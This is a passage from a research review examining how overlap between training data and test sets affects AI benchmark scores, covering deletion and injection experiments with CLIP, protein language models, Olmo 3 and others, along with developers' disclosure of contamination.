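All these methods have trouble detecting text that appeared only a few times in the training data, and a developer could defeat them by fine-tuning the model not to reveal that data. They also look for memorised test material, so they don't measure domain overlap. Boglioni and colleagues tried two detection methods and got mostly inconclusive results, which is fairly typical. A positive result can be strong evidence of contamination, but a negative one doesn't establish much.

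### A theoretical bound on error

Learning theory has a formal link between similarity and error. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, consider a classifier that trains on data from one distribution, $S$, and then works on data from another, $T$. Let $H$ be the set of classifiers the learner can choose from. For every classifier $h$ in $H$,

$$\varepsilon_T(h) \le \varepsilon_S(h) + \tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) + \lambda.$$

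In words, the error on the new domain is at most the error on the old domain, plus a distance between the domains, plus a term $\lambda$. This last term is the smallest total error that any single classifier in $H$ could achieve on the two domains together. If it is large, no classifier suits both. The distance term is

$$\tfrac{1}{2} d_{H\Delta H}(S, T) = \sup_{h, h' \in H} \left| \Pr_{x \sim S}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] - \Pr_{x \sim T}[h(x) \ne h'(x)] \right|.$$

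It is large if there are two classifiers that disagree much more often on one domain than on the other.

For a web-scale model, none of the three terms gives a useful number. A language model has no error rate on web text for a task like choosing between options A and D. Calculating $\lambda$ would require labelled data from both domains and the best possible joint classifier. Large neural networks are so flexible that some pair of them probably agrees on nearly all web text and disagrees on nearly all test items, which puts the distance close to 1. The bound then guarantees only that the error is at most about 100%.

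The distance would be a poor guide to overlap even if someone could calculate it. Suppose a share $\alpha$ of the training data comes from the test domain and the rest comes from other web text $W$, so that $S = (1-\alpha)W + \alpha T$. The probabilities in the formula mix in the same proportions, so the distance from $S$ to $T$ is $(1-\alpha)$ times the distance from $W$ to $T$. If $\alpha$ is one in a million, the distance shrinks by only a millionth, but in a corpus of billions of documents that share could include every item in the test. Measures like $s(t)$ avoid this problem because they use only the closest training data.

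### Common concepts and familiar pairs in images

Udandarao and colleagues compared their concept counts with the scores of 34 models: 10 versions of CLIP and 24 models that generate images from text. The training datasets ranged from 3 million to 400 million image–caption pairs. For the CLIP models, accuracy on a concept rose by roughly the same amount each time its count in the training data grew tenfold:

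$$\text{accuracy}(c) \approx \alpha + \beta \log_{10} f(c).$$

Here $f(c)$ is the concept's count, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants fitted to the data. If going from 100 to 1,000 pictures of some bird adds five points, adding another five requires going from 1,000 to 10,000. Ratings of the generated images followed the same pattern. Over two-thirds of the concepts were very rare in the training data.

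The plots average over many concepts with similar counts, so the trend is much tidier than the results for single concepts would be. The trend still held after the researchers deleted the 50 million training samples most similar to the tests and retrained CLIP, although absolute scores fell. It also held for models trained entirely on synthetic images. Near copies of test images therefore can't fully explain the trend.

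The researchers also built a test called "Let It Wag!" from 290 of the rarest concepts. Forty CLIP models were up to 20 percentage points less accurate on it than on ImageNet, and the gap was smaller for more capable models. But the rare concepts include the wormsnake and the tropical kingbird, which are easy to confuse with related species, so part of the drop may be unrelated to frequency.

Udandarao and colleagues conclude that these models do not show "zero-shot" generalisation. This is right under the older definition, which requires unseen classes. But recognising a new photograph of a familiar object is also a kind of generalisation, and their results are not evidence that the models lack it.

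An image can also combine a common object with something it rarely appears with. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, generated 200,000 images that each paired an object from an ImageNet class with something else. They then asked CLIP to name the ImageNet class. The correlation between accuracy and the pair's pointwise mutual information (PMI) in the training captions was 0.97. Accuracy was 14 percentage points higher for the 5% of images with the highest PMI than for the 5% with the lowest.

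The gap shows the size of the effect better than the correlation does. CLIP either names an image correctly or it doesn't, so a correlation of 0.97 is only possible between averages over groups of images. For individual images it would be far weaker. The image generator may also draw unusual pairs badly, which would make them harder for any model to recognise.

Qu and Xie's second experiment, which pasted a small picture of another object into real ImageNet photographs, largely removes that problem. The correlation was 0.75 and the gap was 10 points. Fine-tuning CLIP on pasted images cut the gap to one point on new pasted images but barely helped on the generated images.

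Wiedemer, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Pretraining Frequency Predicts Compositional Generalization of CLIP on Real-World Tasks*, seem to find the opposite. They selected test images and captions whose objects all appeared in the training data, but never in the same combination. CLIP found the right image for a caption about as often with these new combinations as with familiar ones. How often the individual objects appeared in the training data predicted its success.

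The two results are compatible. Qu and Xie asked for a single correct label when a second, competing object was present. Wiedemer and colleagues mainly counted a search as successful if the right image was among the top ten results, so a model could succeed by recognising each object separately. Some of their combinations may also have appeared in the training data, because they counted an object as present in a training sample only if the caption mentioned it and the tagging model detected it, and captions often leave out background objects. Together, the studies suggest that CLIP can handle new combinations of common objects, but less reliably when the pairing is unusual.

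### Language benchmarks that do not follow similarity

Yauney and colleagues tested the common assumption that language models do better on tasks that resemble their pretraining data. They first kept the task the same and changed the language. Pythia-6.9B, an open model trained on the mostly English Pile, classified posts by which of two online forums they came from. Its accuracy was highest in English and tended to fall as the researchers translated more of each post.

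The study then compared different tasks, using the multiple-choice part of BIG-bench Lite, a varied collection. For Pythia, the rank correlation between a task's zero-shot score and its average $s(t)$ was only 0.08. The study calculated 30 such correlations, for several models and measures, and none was statistically significant after a correction for the number of tests. Within a task, the items that Pythia answered correctly were no closer to documents in the Pile than the ones it got wrong. The similarity measures also did not correlate significantly with one another.

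These negative results don't rule out a real but moderate correlation, which could easily fail to reach significance because BIG-bench Lite has only a couple of dozen tasks. The strongest correlation was −0.67, between the scores of Flan-T5, an instruction-tuned model, and a measure of how differently two datasets use pairs of words. The assumption predicts a negative correlation here, and this one would have been significant if it had been the only one tested. Yauney and colleagues also say they have not disproved the assumption, since all the tasks may be so similar to the pretraining data that the remaining differences don't matter.

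Their most convincing evidence comes from a simple variation on the forum task, in which they asked the model whether a post had gone up before or after noon. The posts were about as similar to the pretraining data as before, but the model did no better than guessing, which shows that a task can be hard even when its text is familiar.

### The measure, the task or the unit of comparison

The image and language results conflict partly because the studies measured different things. Udandarao and colleagues counted how often a concept appears, whereas $s(t)$ gives only the distance to the closest document. In a web-sized corpus, most questions probably have some close neighbour, so $s(t)$ may vary too little to be informative. Yauney and colleagues cite earlier studies in which language models answered more questions correctly when the names or numbers in them were common in the pretraining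 data.

The type of task also matters. To name an object in a picture, a model must have learnt to match the word to the object's appearance, so more training examples of that object help directly. Seeing everyday words more often in training gives a model no such advantage on a logic puzzle written in them.

But the unit of comparison seems to matter most. The language experiment with the forum posts compared versions of one task, and the scores tracked similarity. BIG-bench Lite compares different tasks, whose difficulty varies so much that it can hide any effect of similarity. Comparing items within a task doesn't fully solve this, because the items vary in difficulty too.

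Kim and colleagues used a cleaner design, keeping the tests fixed and changing the training data. They trained models with 400 million to 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on four web corpora and tested them on ten benchmarks. On each benchmark, models did better when their training corpus had a lower unigram cross-entropy, meaning its vocabulary was closer to the benchmark's. FineWeb-Edu, a corpus of educational web pages, gave the best results on school science questions, while the older C4 corpus gave better results on everyday physical reasoning.

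Four corpora are a small sample and differ in more than vocabulary, so Kim and colleagues also selected documents from within a single corpus, DCLM. They ranked its documents by how much each one brought the vocabulary closer to that of seven target benchmarks, kept the top 80%, 60%, 40% or 20%, and trained a new model on the same amount of text each time. Models trained on stricter selections did better on the seven targets, but average accuracy on four other benchmarks showed no clear trend.

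At the strictest setting, the gain on the targets was 4.1 points in one matched comparison. After the researchers removed all documents that a 13-word search had flagged, selected again and retrained, the gain was still 3.4 points. Paraphrased test items could account for some of that, since the search would miss them. Still, the experiment is good evidence that domain overlap can raise a zero-shot score by several points without copied test items. Because the researchers selected documents to suit known benchmarks, they treat the gain as an upper limit on the effect of vocabulary, not an estimate for unseen tests.

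The scoring method probably contributes to the effect. The software picks the option to which the model assigns the highest probability, so a model whose training data often contains the benchmark's vocabulary has an advantage that may disappear when the model has to write out its own answer. The measure also failed to rank corpora correctly on tests of grammar, arithmetic and languages other than English.

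### Overlapping items may simply be easier

Most overlap studies, like the formula for inflation, assume that covered and uncovered test items are equally hard. *Our Own Jev* (Weng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that this assumption can be very wrong. The researchers trained models at PayPal to sort records of AI-assisted coding sessions using a short summary of each, for example by whether the session involved any coding. After testing the models on 200 held-out sessions, they discovered that 56 overlapped with the training data. Half of the 56 had been used in an earlier round of training, and the other half had the same summary as a different session in the training data.

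They had also tested a system with no training on these records. On the coding question it scored 83.9% on the 56 overlapping sessions and 68.1% on the other 144. Exposure can't explain this 15.8-point gap. With so few sessions, the margin of error is about 12 points either way, but the gap is unlikely to be pure chance. Sessions with identical summaries may well be routine ones that are easy to classify.

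Weng and colleagues report that the trained models scored 1.5 to 3.8 points lower on the 144 clean sessions than on all 200. The untrained system's accuracy on the coding question also fell when the overlapping sessions were left out, by 4.4 points, from 72.5% to 68.1%. Differences in difficulty, rather than contamination, could therefore account for the entire drop in the trained models' scores.

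A better estimate subtracts the gap for a model without exposure from the gap for the exposed model:

$$(a_1 - b_1) - (a_0 - b_0).$$

As before, $a$ is accuracy on covered items and $b$ is accuracy on the rest. The subscript 1 marks the exposed model and 0 the unexposed one. Huang and colleagues used the same idea for video when they subtracted the results for hand-crafted features. The approach worked for Weng and colleagues because the sessions were private. For public benchmarks, a capable model with no exposure is hard to find. Udandarao and colleagues found that concept frequencies in four image datasets were strongly correlated, with coefficients from 0.63 to 0.97, even though different people had collected and filtered the datasets differently. Separate web crawls may therefore expose models to much the same material.

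This problem affects the contamination checks that developers publish. *IronLLM* (2026), a report on a family of small language models, uses n-gram matching and an embedding search to find overlap, then compares scores on the original and cleaned benchmarks. Most scores changed by less than 2.5 points, and several went up. This suggests that the overlap the searches found did little to raise scores, but each change also reflects any difference in difficulty between the removed and remaining items. If the removed items were harder than average, that difference could hide the effect of exposure.

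### How much developers disclose

Most developers don't publish even an imperfect check. Zhang and colleagues reviewed 30 language models whose results came out before September 2024 and found usable information on overlap for nine. Four had open training data, and the developers of the other five had published an analysis or described how they removed test material. Three of the nine qualified only after the researchers contacted the developers. In their 2025 paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, Zhang and colleagues argue that anyone who reports results on a public test should also publish overlap statistics or the training data, much as statisticians are expected to publish confidence intervals.

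The standard was low because the review did not judge the quality of an analysis. GPT-4 passed, even though Zhang and colleagues also use it as a warning. OpenAI had reported no contamination in its results on Codeforces programming problems, but an outside test found that the model solved ten out of ten problems from before 2021 and none of a set of more recent ones. The researchers also tried to get developers to adopt a shared protocol. Writer, Meta and Cohere showed interest, but few developers had a reason to take part.

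Later reviews used stricter criteria and found no developer that met them. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) scored 13 companies and concluded that none adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests. The average overall transparency score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though many of the questions had also changed.

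Islam and Zaman (2026), in *What Carries Forward?*, applied the index's pretraining criteria to 41 releases from 17 model families, with a cutoff in August 2026. None met the criterion on overlap. That criterion required more than figures for a few selected benchmarks, so Llama 3.1 failed, although it had passed Zhang and colleagues' review. The change from nine models out of 30 to none out of 41 therefore reflects a higher standard and is not evidence that developers have become more secretive about overlap. Fourteen of the 41 releases came with enough information for outsiders to reconstruct the training data and measure overlap themselves. For the other 27, outsiders have to rely on the developer's account or on tests of the model's behaviour.

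## What happens to zero-shot scores when similar data is removed before pretraining?

Researchers can test whether overlap raises a score by deleting the similar data, training a new model on the rest and running the same test again. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between overlap and score, because the difficulty of the items can't explain a change in score on the same test.

The drawback is that these experiments take a lot of computing power, since every version of the data needs its own model. Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2023) trained dozens of small CLIP models for *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?*, and each took several days on eight data-centre processors. These experiments also require open training data, so they use models much smaller than the best ones of their time.

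### Deleting near copies of test images

ImageNet-Sketch contains about 50,000 sketches of the objects in ImageNet. It was designed to test whether models trained on ImageNet's photographs would recognise the same objects in another style. The sketches are *out-of-distribution* for those models, meaning that they differ in kind from the training data. CLIP does far better on this test than models trained on ImageNet, but CLIP learns from web images, which include plenty of sketches.

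Mayilvahanan and colleagues studied versions of CLIP trained on LAION-400M, an open collection of about 400 million captioned web images. LAION-400M contained near duplicates of 3.1% of the test sketches, compared with 0.04% for ImageNet's training set. CLIP recognised 35% of the sketches that had no close counterpart in LAION and up to 69% of those with a duplicate there. This gap of up to 34 points may not be due entirely to close matches in the training data.

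The researchers made LAION as unlike the test images as ImageNet's training set is. They first removed duplicates within LAION, which left about 200 million images, and then added ImageNet's training images. For each test image $t$, they used embeddings from another CLIP model to find $s_I(t)$, the similarity between $t$ and its nearest neighbour in ImageNet's training set. They call the set of these values for all test images the *similarity gap*. They then deleted every LAION image $x$ for which $\operatorname{sim}(t, x) > s_I(t)$ for at least one test image $t$.

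Suppose the ImageNet picture closest to a test sketch of a violin has a similarity of 0.60. Filtering removes every web image with a similarity above 0.60 to this sketch. An image at 0.59 stays unless it is too similar to another test image. After filtering, no test sketch has a closer match in the training data than it has in ImageNet.

For ImageNet-Sketch, this meant deleting 8.3 million images, or 4% of the total, and accuracy fell from 50.2% to 44.8%. Having less data can't explain the drop, because accuracy rose slightly, from 48.6% to 50.2%, when the researchers separately removed the half of the 200 million images least like the test sketches. On ImageNet-R, a test made up mostly of paintings and other artistic versions of objects, the same procedure lowered accuracy from 72.9% to 69.5%. On four tests made up mainly of photographs, it changed the score by less than half a point, but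 it also deleted fewer than 400,000 images for each test.

The researchers then compared CLIP's sketch result with those of models trained only on ImageNet. For those models, accuracy on sketches rises predictably with accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs. After the deletion, CLIP scored 68.3% on the photographs. An ImageNet-trained model with that score should get about 14% on the sketches, but CLIP still got 44.8%. Mayilvahanan and colleagues conclude that close matches in the training data explain only a small part of CLIP's advantage, and credit the scale and diversity of that data for much of the rest.

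But the procedure equalises only the distance to the closest training image, not the number of images just beyond it. The researchers counted the images whose similarity was more than 90% of the cutoff. For the sketch test, they found 8.9 million in the pruned web data and 131,000 in ImageNet, so CLIP still had nearly 70 times as many fairly close images to learn from. Many of these could have been sketches.

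### Deleting every drawing and painting

Much the same group then removed a whole domain to get a training set with no "renditions", their word for sketches, paintings, clip art and similar pictures. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes *sample contamination*, where the training data contains copies of particular test images, from *domain contamination*, its term for domain overlap.

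The researchers labelled 19,000 random LAION images by hand as natural, rendition or ambiguous, and used 13,000 of these to train classifiers to sort the other 200 million. Because a few stray drawings could spoil the experiment, they made the classifier for natural images very strict. On a validation set, 98% of the images it accepted were natural, but it accepted only 41% of the natural images in the set. This left a training set of 57 million images, called LAION-Natural. A second classifier produced a set of 16 million renditions.

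The test sets also needed cleaning. By the classifiers' estimate, nearly 10% of the images in ImageNet-R were natural, so a model could score points on this "rendition" test by recognising photographs.

The researchers trained CLIP from scratch on several sets of 57 million images and tested it on the cleaned benchmarks. The table gives average accuracy over five tests of natural images and seven of renditions.

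| Training data | Natural images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural images only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random web images | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural images, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural images, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

CLIP lost more than half of its accuracy on renditions when it was trained without them, but none of its accuracy on photographs. Removing training images that closely matched the test images lowered its accuracy on sketches by only about a tenth.

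The two mixed sets are the most informative controls because they show that CLIP's loss on drawings comes from the missing renditions. The strict classifier also removed collages, pictures consisting mainly of text and many other ambiguous images, and their absence might have hurt CLIP on drawings. But the mixed sets lack most of these images too, and CLIP did as well after training on them as after training on a random sample of the web, which still contains them.

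The 16 million renditions probably include near copies of some test images, so the 23-point difference between the first and third rows reflects both duplicates and domain overlap. Removing all the close matches lowered CLIP's score on the sketch test by only about five points, so most of the 23 points are probably due to domain overlap. The two experiments used different tests and training sets, so the exact share can't be calculated by subtraction.

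### Why the two results are compatible

Mayilvahanan and colleagues ran their new classifiers on the data from the 2023 experiment and found that many renditions remained. They checked the version that the earlier team had pruned against all six tests at once. CLIP had scored 44.1% on the sketches after training on this version. About 11.8% of its images, or roughly 22 million, were renditions, down from 13.9% before the pruning. Even the classifiers' strict setting, which misses many renditions, put the share at 6.4%. In ImageNet, the share was about 1%.

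The first experiment removed the drawings that most resembled the test sketches and left millions of others. It supports the claim that CLIP can recognise a sketch without having trained on a close match. The second experiment supports the claim that CLIP does this well largely because it has trained on other drawings and paintings. Neither experiment supports the broader conclusion people had drawn from CLIP's results, that it recognises objects about as well in styles missing from its training data as in familiar ones.

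The 2024 paper says web-scale training creates an "illusion" of out-of-distribution generalisation. This is a fair criticism of the label "out-of-distribution", since a sketch test that deserved the label for ImageNet models doesn't deserve it for CLIP. But it doesn't mean that CLIP's ability to recognise sketches is an illusion, because domain overlap doesn't undermine a claim about what a model can do now.

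CLIP's 17.8% without renditions is also far better than guessing, which would give about 1% or less with hundreds of classes. Photographs evidently teach it something about drawings. Some of that accuracy may come from drawings the classifier missed, because 98% precision still allows about a million images of other kinds in a set of 57 million. The researchers found that adding a few renditions helps more than adding many more photographs, so even a small number of missed drawings could matter.

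### Drawings of other objects

If CLIP needs to train on drawings, those drawings might have to show the objects in the test, or drawings of anything might be enough. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025), in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*, tested this by assembling their training data from separate sets of images instead of filtering a web crawl. They started with a base set that was almost all photographs and covered every test class, then added labelled pictures in up to five other styles: clip art, infographics, paintings, sketches and "quickdraw" doodles.

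The sketch test always used the same classes. CLIP had trained on photographs of objects in these classes, but only the model in the last row had trained on sketches of them.

| Added to the photographs | Accuracy on sketches of the test classes |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
| The four other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| The four other styles and sketches of different classes that were also answer options | 28.1% |
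| The four other styles and sketches of different classes that were not answer options | 36.9% |
| The four other styles and sketches that included the test classes | 44.3% |

Training on paintings, clip art and other non-sketch images raised accuracy on sketches by more than ten points, which Kempf and colleagues call *domain generalisation*. Adding sketches of objects other than those being tested raised it further, but only if those extra objects were not among the possible answers. The researchers suspect that when every sketch in the training data shows one of a limited set of objects, CLIP comes to associate sketches with those objects and wrongly picks them in the test if they are available as answers.

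When trained without sketches of the test classes, CLIP at best made up 70% of the difference between training on photographs alone and training on all the data. This is good evidence of *compositional generalisation*, the ability to combine a familiar object with a familiar style for the first time. The remaining seven points are roughly what CLIP gains from sketches of the test classes.

CLIP recognised 50.7% of doodles from classes whose doodles it had trained on, but only 1.7% of doodles from other classes. Its internal processing of doodles also had less in common with its processing of other styles, so it may have learnt doodles largely separately from other pictures. A model can therefore be familiar with a style and know an object from photographs, yet still fail to recognise the object in that style.

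Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalisation may explain why CLIP did so well after the 2023 deletion, though they say this needs further work. On their reading, CLIP no longer had close matches for a test sketch of a dog, but it could combine what it had learned from photographs of dogs and from sketches of other things. The pruned data probably still contained some sketches of dogs that were less similar to the test sketch. If so, CLIP relied less on combining the two.

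Controlling the data limited the study's scale. The base sets had between half a million and ten million images, and even at that size the whole study took about 25,000 hours of processor time. The main results were consistent across three base sets and several types of network.

### Protein models and an unchanged validation score

*Protein language models* learn from sequences of amino acids much as text models learn from sequences of words. Biologists pretrain them on a large share of all known sequences, then train them further to predict what proteins do. Many proteins descend from a common ancestor and have similar sequences, a relationship called *homology*. So a test protein that is absent from the pretraining data may still have close relatives there, much like paraphrases in text data.

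*Evaluating out of distribution generalization of protein language models* (2026) describes an experiment that varied only the overlap between the pretraining data and the test set, keeping the architecture, computing budget and later training the same. The researchers divided protein sequences into training, validation and test sets with no detectable homology between them, and used this division for both pretraining and the later task. The task was to find and label protein domains, which are recurring units within a protein.

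More overlap substantially increased the model's sensitivity on the test set (the share of true domains it detected). Its training loss, its ability to predict validation sequences and its results on the validation version of the task barely changed. If the extra data had made the model better at finding domains in general, the validation results should have improved too, so the gain on the test set was specific to the overlap. A team that looked only at loss curves and validation scores would not have noticed that its test score was inflated.

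Szymborski and Emad (2026), in *A flaw in using pretrained protein language models*, trained pairs of small models, withholding the test-set proteins from one model in each pair. Leakage measurably inflated scores for predicting whether two proteins interact, but not necessarily scores on tasks about single proteins, such as assigning descriptive keywords. An estimate of inflation from one task may therefore be wrong for another, even with the same model and the same leaked data.

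Some biologists don't regard this kind of overlap as leakage. *TMbed* (2022), which describes a tool for finding proteins that cross cell membranes, argues that a test should reproduce the conditions of later use. Pretraining typically covers all known sequences, including those of an estimated 490 million membrane proteins that nobody has yet characterised by experiment, and these are the proteins people will use the tool on. A test on proteins from the pretraining data therefore gives a reasonable estimate of how well the tool will work on them, but a less reliable estimate for a newly discovered protein family, whose sequences were not available for pretraining.

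### Arithmetic without zero

Removing a concept from text is harder than removing a protein sequence, because people refer to concepts in many ways. In *Nothing from Something*, Zeng, Griffiths and Lake (2026) asked whether a language model could work out how zero behaves without having learnt it. They pretrained a model with 124 million parameters, the size of the smallest GPT-2, on web text without mathematics. To filter the text, they wrote out numbers below a million as words, then discarded any text that still contained digits or symbols such as "+" and "=". About 45% of the documents remained.

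They then trained the model on 10,000 addition and subtraction problems with two to four single-digit terms. None of these problems had zero as a term or as its answer. They tested the model on problems that did, such as 3 − 3 and 2 + 6 + 0.

The model never learnt to solve problems with zero when its training set had none, even after 50,000 training steps. With 64 such problems in the training set, it solved more than 60% of the test, and with 1,024 it solved more than 90%. A model without language pretraining needed about twice as many examples to reach the same accuracy. Pretraining on ordinary English therefore made zero easier to learn, but the model still needed examples of it.

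The filter removed written arithmetic more thoroughly than it removed zero. The researchers deliberately kept common date and time formats, which often contain the digit 0. Converting numbers to words would also turn "0" into "zero". In the arithmetic training, the digit appeared at the end of answers such as 10 and made up 2.5% of the symbols that the model learnt to produce. This remaining exposure to zero could only have helped the model, so it doesn't undermine the finding that the model failed.

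It is unclear from these results why the model pretrained on filtered text failed, but lack of exposure to zero in pretraining is probably not the main reason. A model pretrained on unfiltered text, with its numbers and symbols intact, failed in the same way. So did two open models with about a billion parameters each, whose pretraining data certainly included zero. But the researchers had given those two models new symbols for every digit and sign, so the models couldn't directly use what they had learned about "0". The model pretrained on unfiltered text had a milder version of this problem, because the arithmetic problems split numbers into symbols differently from its pretraining text.

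Zero may not be a special case. When Zeng and colleagues held out each of the other digits in turn, the model did best with those in the middle of the range and had great difficulty with nine. In base 8, where seven is the highest digit, it had trouble with zero and seven. The researchers suggest that the model can fill a gap between digits it knows but can't extend the range at either end. If so, the experiment measures a general weakness of small models at extrapolating, and is weak evidence about whether much larger models could grasp a new mathematical idea.

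### Deciding what to delete

Each of these experiments depends on a rule for what counts as similar. A filter that misses some of the overlap makes the effect of removing it look too small. A filter that also discards useful but unrelated data makes the effect look too large, unless the experiment includes a control like the mixed sets of natural images and renditions.

The similarity gap relies on embeddings from a CLIP model, and Mayilvahanan and colleagues say they can't guarantee that these identified every highly similar image. They found correlations of 0.80 to 0.93 between these similarities and those from a larger CLIP model across the six tests. This is reassuring, but two models of the same type could easily miss the same images.

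Removing a domain also requires deciding where the domain ends. In 2023, Mayilvahanan and colleagues chose not to attempt this for sketches because they saw no clear way to classify cases such as tattoos or a small drawing on an object in a photograph. A year later, the group classified images by texture, counting those that preserve fine texture as natural and those with flat or simplified texture as renditions. They counted tattoos on a clearly visible hand or back as ambiguous. One researcher labelled all 19,000 images, and when two others relabelled 3,000 of them, the majority label matched the original for 93%.

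Another reasonable rule would have given somewhat different numbers, and drawings are relatively easy to define. ImageNet-A, one of the photographic tests, consists of pictures that an older network got wrong, and they share no style that a classifier could use to filter them out. Kinds of text such as "legal reasoning" or "school science" probably have even less clear boundaries.

It is also uncertain how far the results apply to larger models. In the experiment with natural images, CLIP kept about 40% of its usual accuracy on most rendition tests, whether it trained on 4 million images or 57 million. Mayilvahanan and colleagues expect this ratio to hold for larger datasets, and the results give that some support. But they used the same small network throughout, so the experiment can't show whether a larger one would transfer more from photographs to drawings.

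## What happens when overlapping data is added on purpose?

Researchers can also deliberately add test material, or data that resembles it, to a model's training data. They then know what they added, how often and when, and can compare the model with an otherwise identical one trained without it. This lets them measure how much overlap it takes to change a score and whether the effect lasts.

### Duplicates already in Olmo 3's training data

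To be realistic, an experiment should add about as much overlapping data as real training sets contain. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues estimated that amount by searching Olmo 3's training data for semantic duplicates of test items. Their embedding search covered about 260 gigabytes of text. For each item in two programming benchmarks, MBPP (short exercises for beginners) and CodeForces (competition problems), a language model judged 100 texts from the most similar 0.1%.

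A training text counted as a duplicate if learning to solve it is enough to solve the test item, so a text with a more general problem than the test item also counted. For example, one MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list, and its duplicate is a differently written function that does the same thing.

Every MBPP exercise had at least one duplicate among its 100 closest matches, as did 75.9% of the CodeForces problems. Together, the filters the researchers tried, including those developers use, removed only 10.9% of the CodeForces duplicates and 0.6% of the MBPP ones.

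Spiesberger and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because they searched only 1% of the pretraining data and the judge missed some duplicates. But false matches can greatly inflate a count of items with "at least one" match. If each item were compared with 100 unrelated texts and the judge wrongly accepted 1% of them, about 63% of items would have at least one false match. In a check against human labels, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5% of non-duplicates. A stronger model rechecked the accepted pairs, which should have removed many errors, but the CodeForces figure may still be too high. The MBPP result is more reliable because about 40% of the sampled matches were duplicates. It is also unsurprising, since programmers often write functions like these without having seen the benchmark.

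The search found no duplicates of MuSR, a set of long murder mysteries. For ZebraLogic, a set of logic-grid puzzles, it found exact copies of at least 49.5% of the test in the data for Olmo 3's last training stage, an error the Olmo team has since fixed. An earlier version of the paper put the share at 70%, but the revised figures support that only for the larger puzzles. Olmo 3's ZebraLogic score rose from 28.4% to 32.9% in that stage, probably partly because of the copies. The score had risen more, from 18% to 28.4%, in the previous stage, where the researchers found no duplicates.

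### Training on duplicates of half a benchmark

The researchers then split each benchmark into halves, fine-tuned Olmo 3 on duplicates of one half, and tested it on the original items from both halves. For MuSR, they kept the clues that settle each mystery and generated a new story around them, sometimes with different facts about the innocent suspect. They reworded and rearranged the ZebraLogic puzzles, and they reworded the MBPP questions and produced alternative solutions. Claude Opus 4.5, a stronger model, wrote worked solutions for Olmo 3 to imitate.

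For each benchmark, they also ran a related one as a control: TrueDetective for MuSR, ARC-Challenge for ZebraLogic, and HumanEval, another programming test, for MBPP. The table gives the range where they tried several kinds of semantic duplicate.

| Benchmark | Fine-tuning data | Duplicated half | Untouched half | Related benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MuSR | None | 66.0% | 66.0% | 28.3% |
| MuSR | Exact duplicates | 87.9% | 87.3% | 27.7% |
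| MuSR | Semantic duplicates | 85.7–87.5% | 86.0–87.9% | 28.3–29.8% |
| ZebraLogic | None | 36.9% | 36.9% | 50.1% |
| ZebraLogic | Exact duplicates | 48.4% | 43.4% | 49.5% |
| ZebraLogic | Semantic duplicates | 28.0–39.2% | 28.4–36.8% | 49.3–50.7% |
| MBPP | None | 46.4% | 46.4% | 55.3% |
| MBPP | Exact duplicates | 63.0% | 48.8% | 49.2% |
| MBPP | Semantic duplicates | 55.1% | 53.6% | 67.0% |

On MuSR, the untouched half improved as much as the duplicated half, so the model gained nothing measurable from training on particular mysteries. It learnt to solve mysteries of this type, which all come from the same story-generating program and ask the model to choose between two suspects. The untouched half improved because of domain overlap and task familiarity, not contamination. Some of the gain also came from the worked solutions, since solutions from a better teacher model produced a larger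 gain.

Results differed on the other benchmarks. On ZebraLogic, semantic duplicates barely helped, and the most heavily altered ones lowered accuracy by more than eight points. Exact duplicates raised accuracy on both the copied puzzles and the untouched ones, but many of the untouched puzzles were already in Olmo 3's training data. On MBPP, exact duplicates raised accuracy by 17 points on the copied exercises and by only two on the rest, which looks like memorisation. Alternative solutions produced smaller gains that were more even across the two groups.

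### Is the generalisation shallow?

Spiesberger and colleagues use *shallow generalisation* for a gain that extends to other items in the same benchmark but not to related benchmarks. Only the MuSR results clearly show a gain on other items in the same benchmark. The evidence that this gain doesn't extend to related benchmarks is weak, because Olmo 3 scored 28% on TrueDetective, where guessing gives about 24%, and a test that is far too hard for a model may not show a real improvement. ARC-Challenge is a poor control for logic puzzles because it consists of science questions. The researchers acknowledge both problems.

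The MBPP results contradict the pattern. The model's HumanEval score rose by nearly 12 points, more than its MBPP score did. The margins of error are wide enough that chance could explain part of this gain, and part of the seven-point gain on the untouched half of MBPP. Taken at face value, the results suggest that the training improved the model's programming in general.

To check whether similar subject matter was enough to raise accuracy, the researchers also fine-tuned Olmo 3 on the non-duplicate training texts closest to each benchmark. Accuracy on MuSR hardly changed. They conclude that duplication causes the gains, but the MuSR comparison can't establish this, because the closest texts had a similarity of only about 0.4 and none resembled a MuSR mystery. The untouched half is a better test, and it shows that accuracy rises just as much on new mysteries of the same type. The comparison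 is fairer for MBPP, but there the similar texts gave 48.8% on the untouched half against 53.6% for semantic duplicates, a gap within the margin of error.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that training on material from a benchmark's narrow domain can raise a model's scores on items that were not in its training data. It is still unclear whether that skill extends beyond the benchmark.

### A smaller dose

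In those experiments the model trained only on duplicates. Spiesberger and colleagues estimated from MBPP that about 4 in 10,000 training texts duplicate any given test item, and they applied this rate to MuSR to imitate ordinary contamination. They trained one set of models on 10,000 ordinary instruction examples and another on the same examples with 500 replaced by semantic duplicates, four for each of 125 MuSR mysteries.

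After ten passes through the data, the contaminated models scored higher than their clean counterparts on the 125 mysteries that had not been duplicated. The lead was 11.4 points for Olmo 3, 9.9 for Alibaba's open-weight Qwen3 and 11.4 for its open-weight Qwen3.5. On the duplicated mysteries, the lead was 13 to 17 points. An earlier version of the paper reported a larger gain on the untouched mysteries, 13 to 19 points.

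The Olmo 3 result is the weakest of the three. Halfway through training, its two versions did equally well on the untouched mysteries, while both Qwen models already showed a clear difference between versions. Part of Olmo 3's final gap comes from the clean version later falling from 57.4% to 51.0%, about what guessing between two suspects would give.

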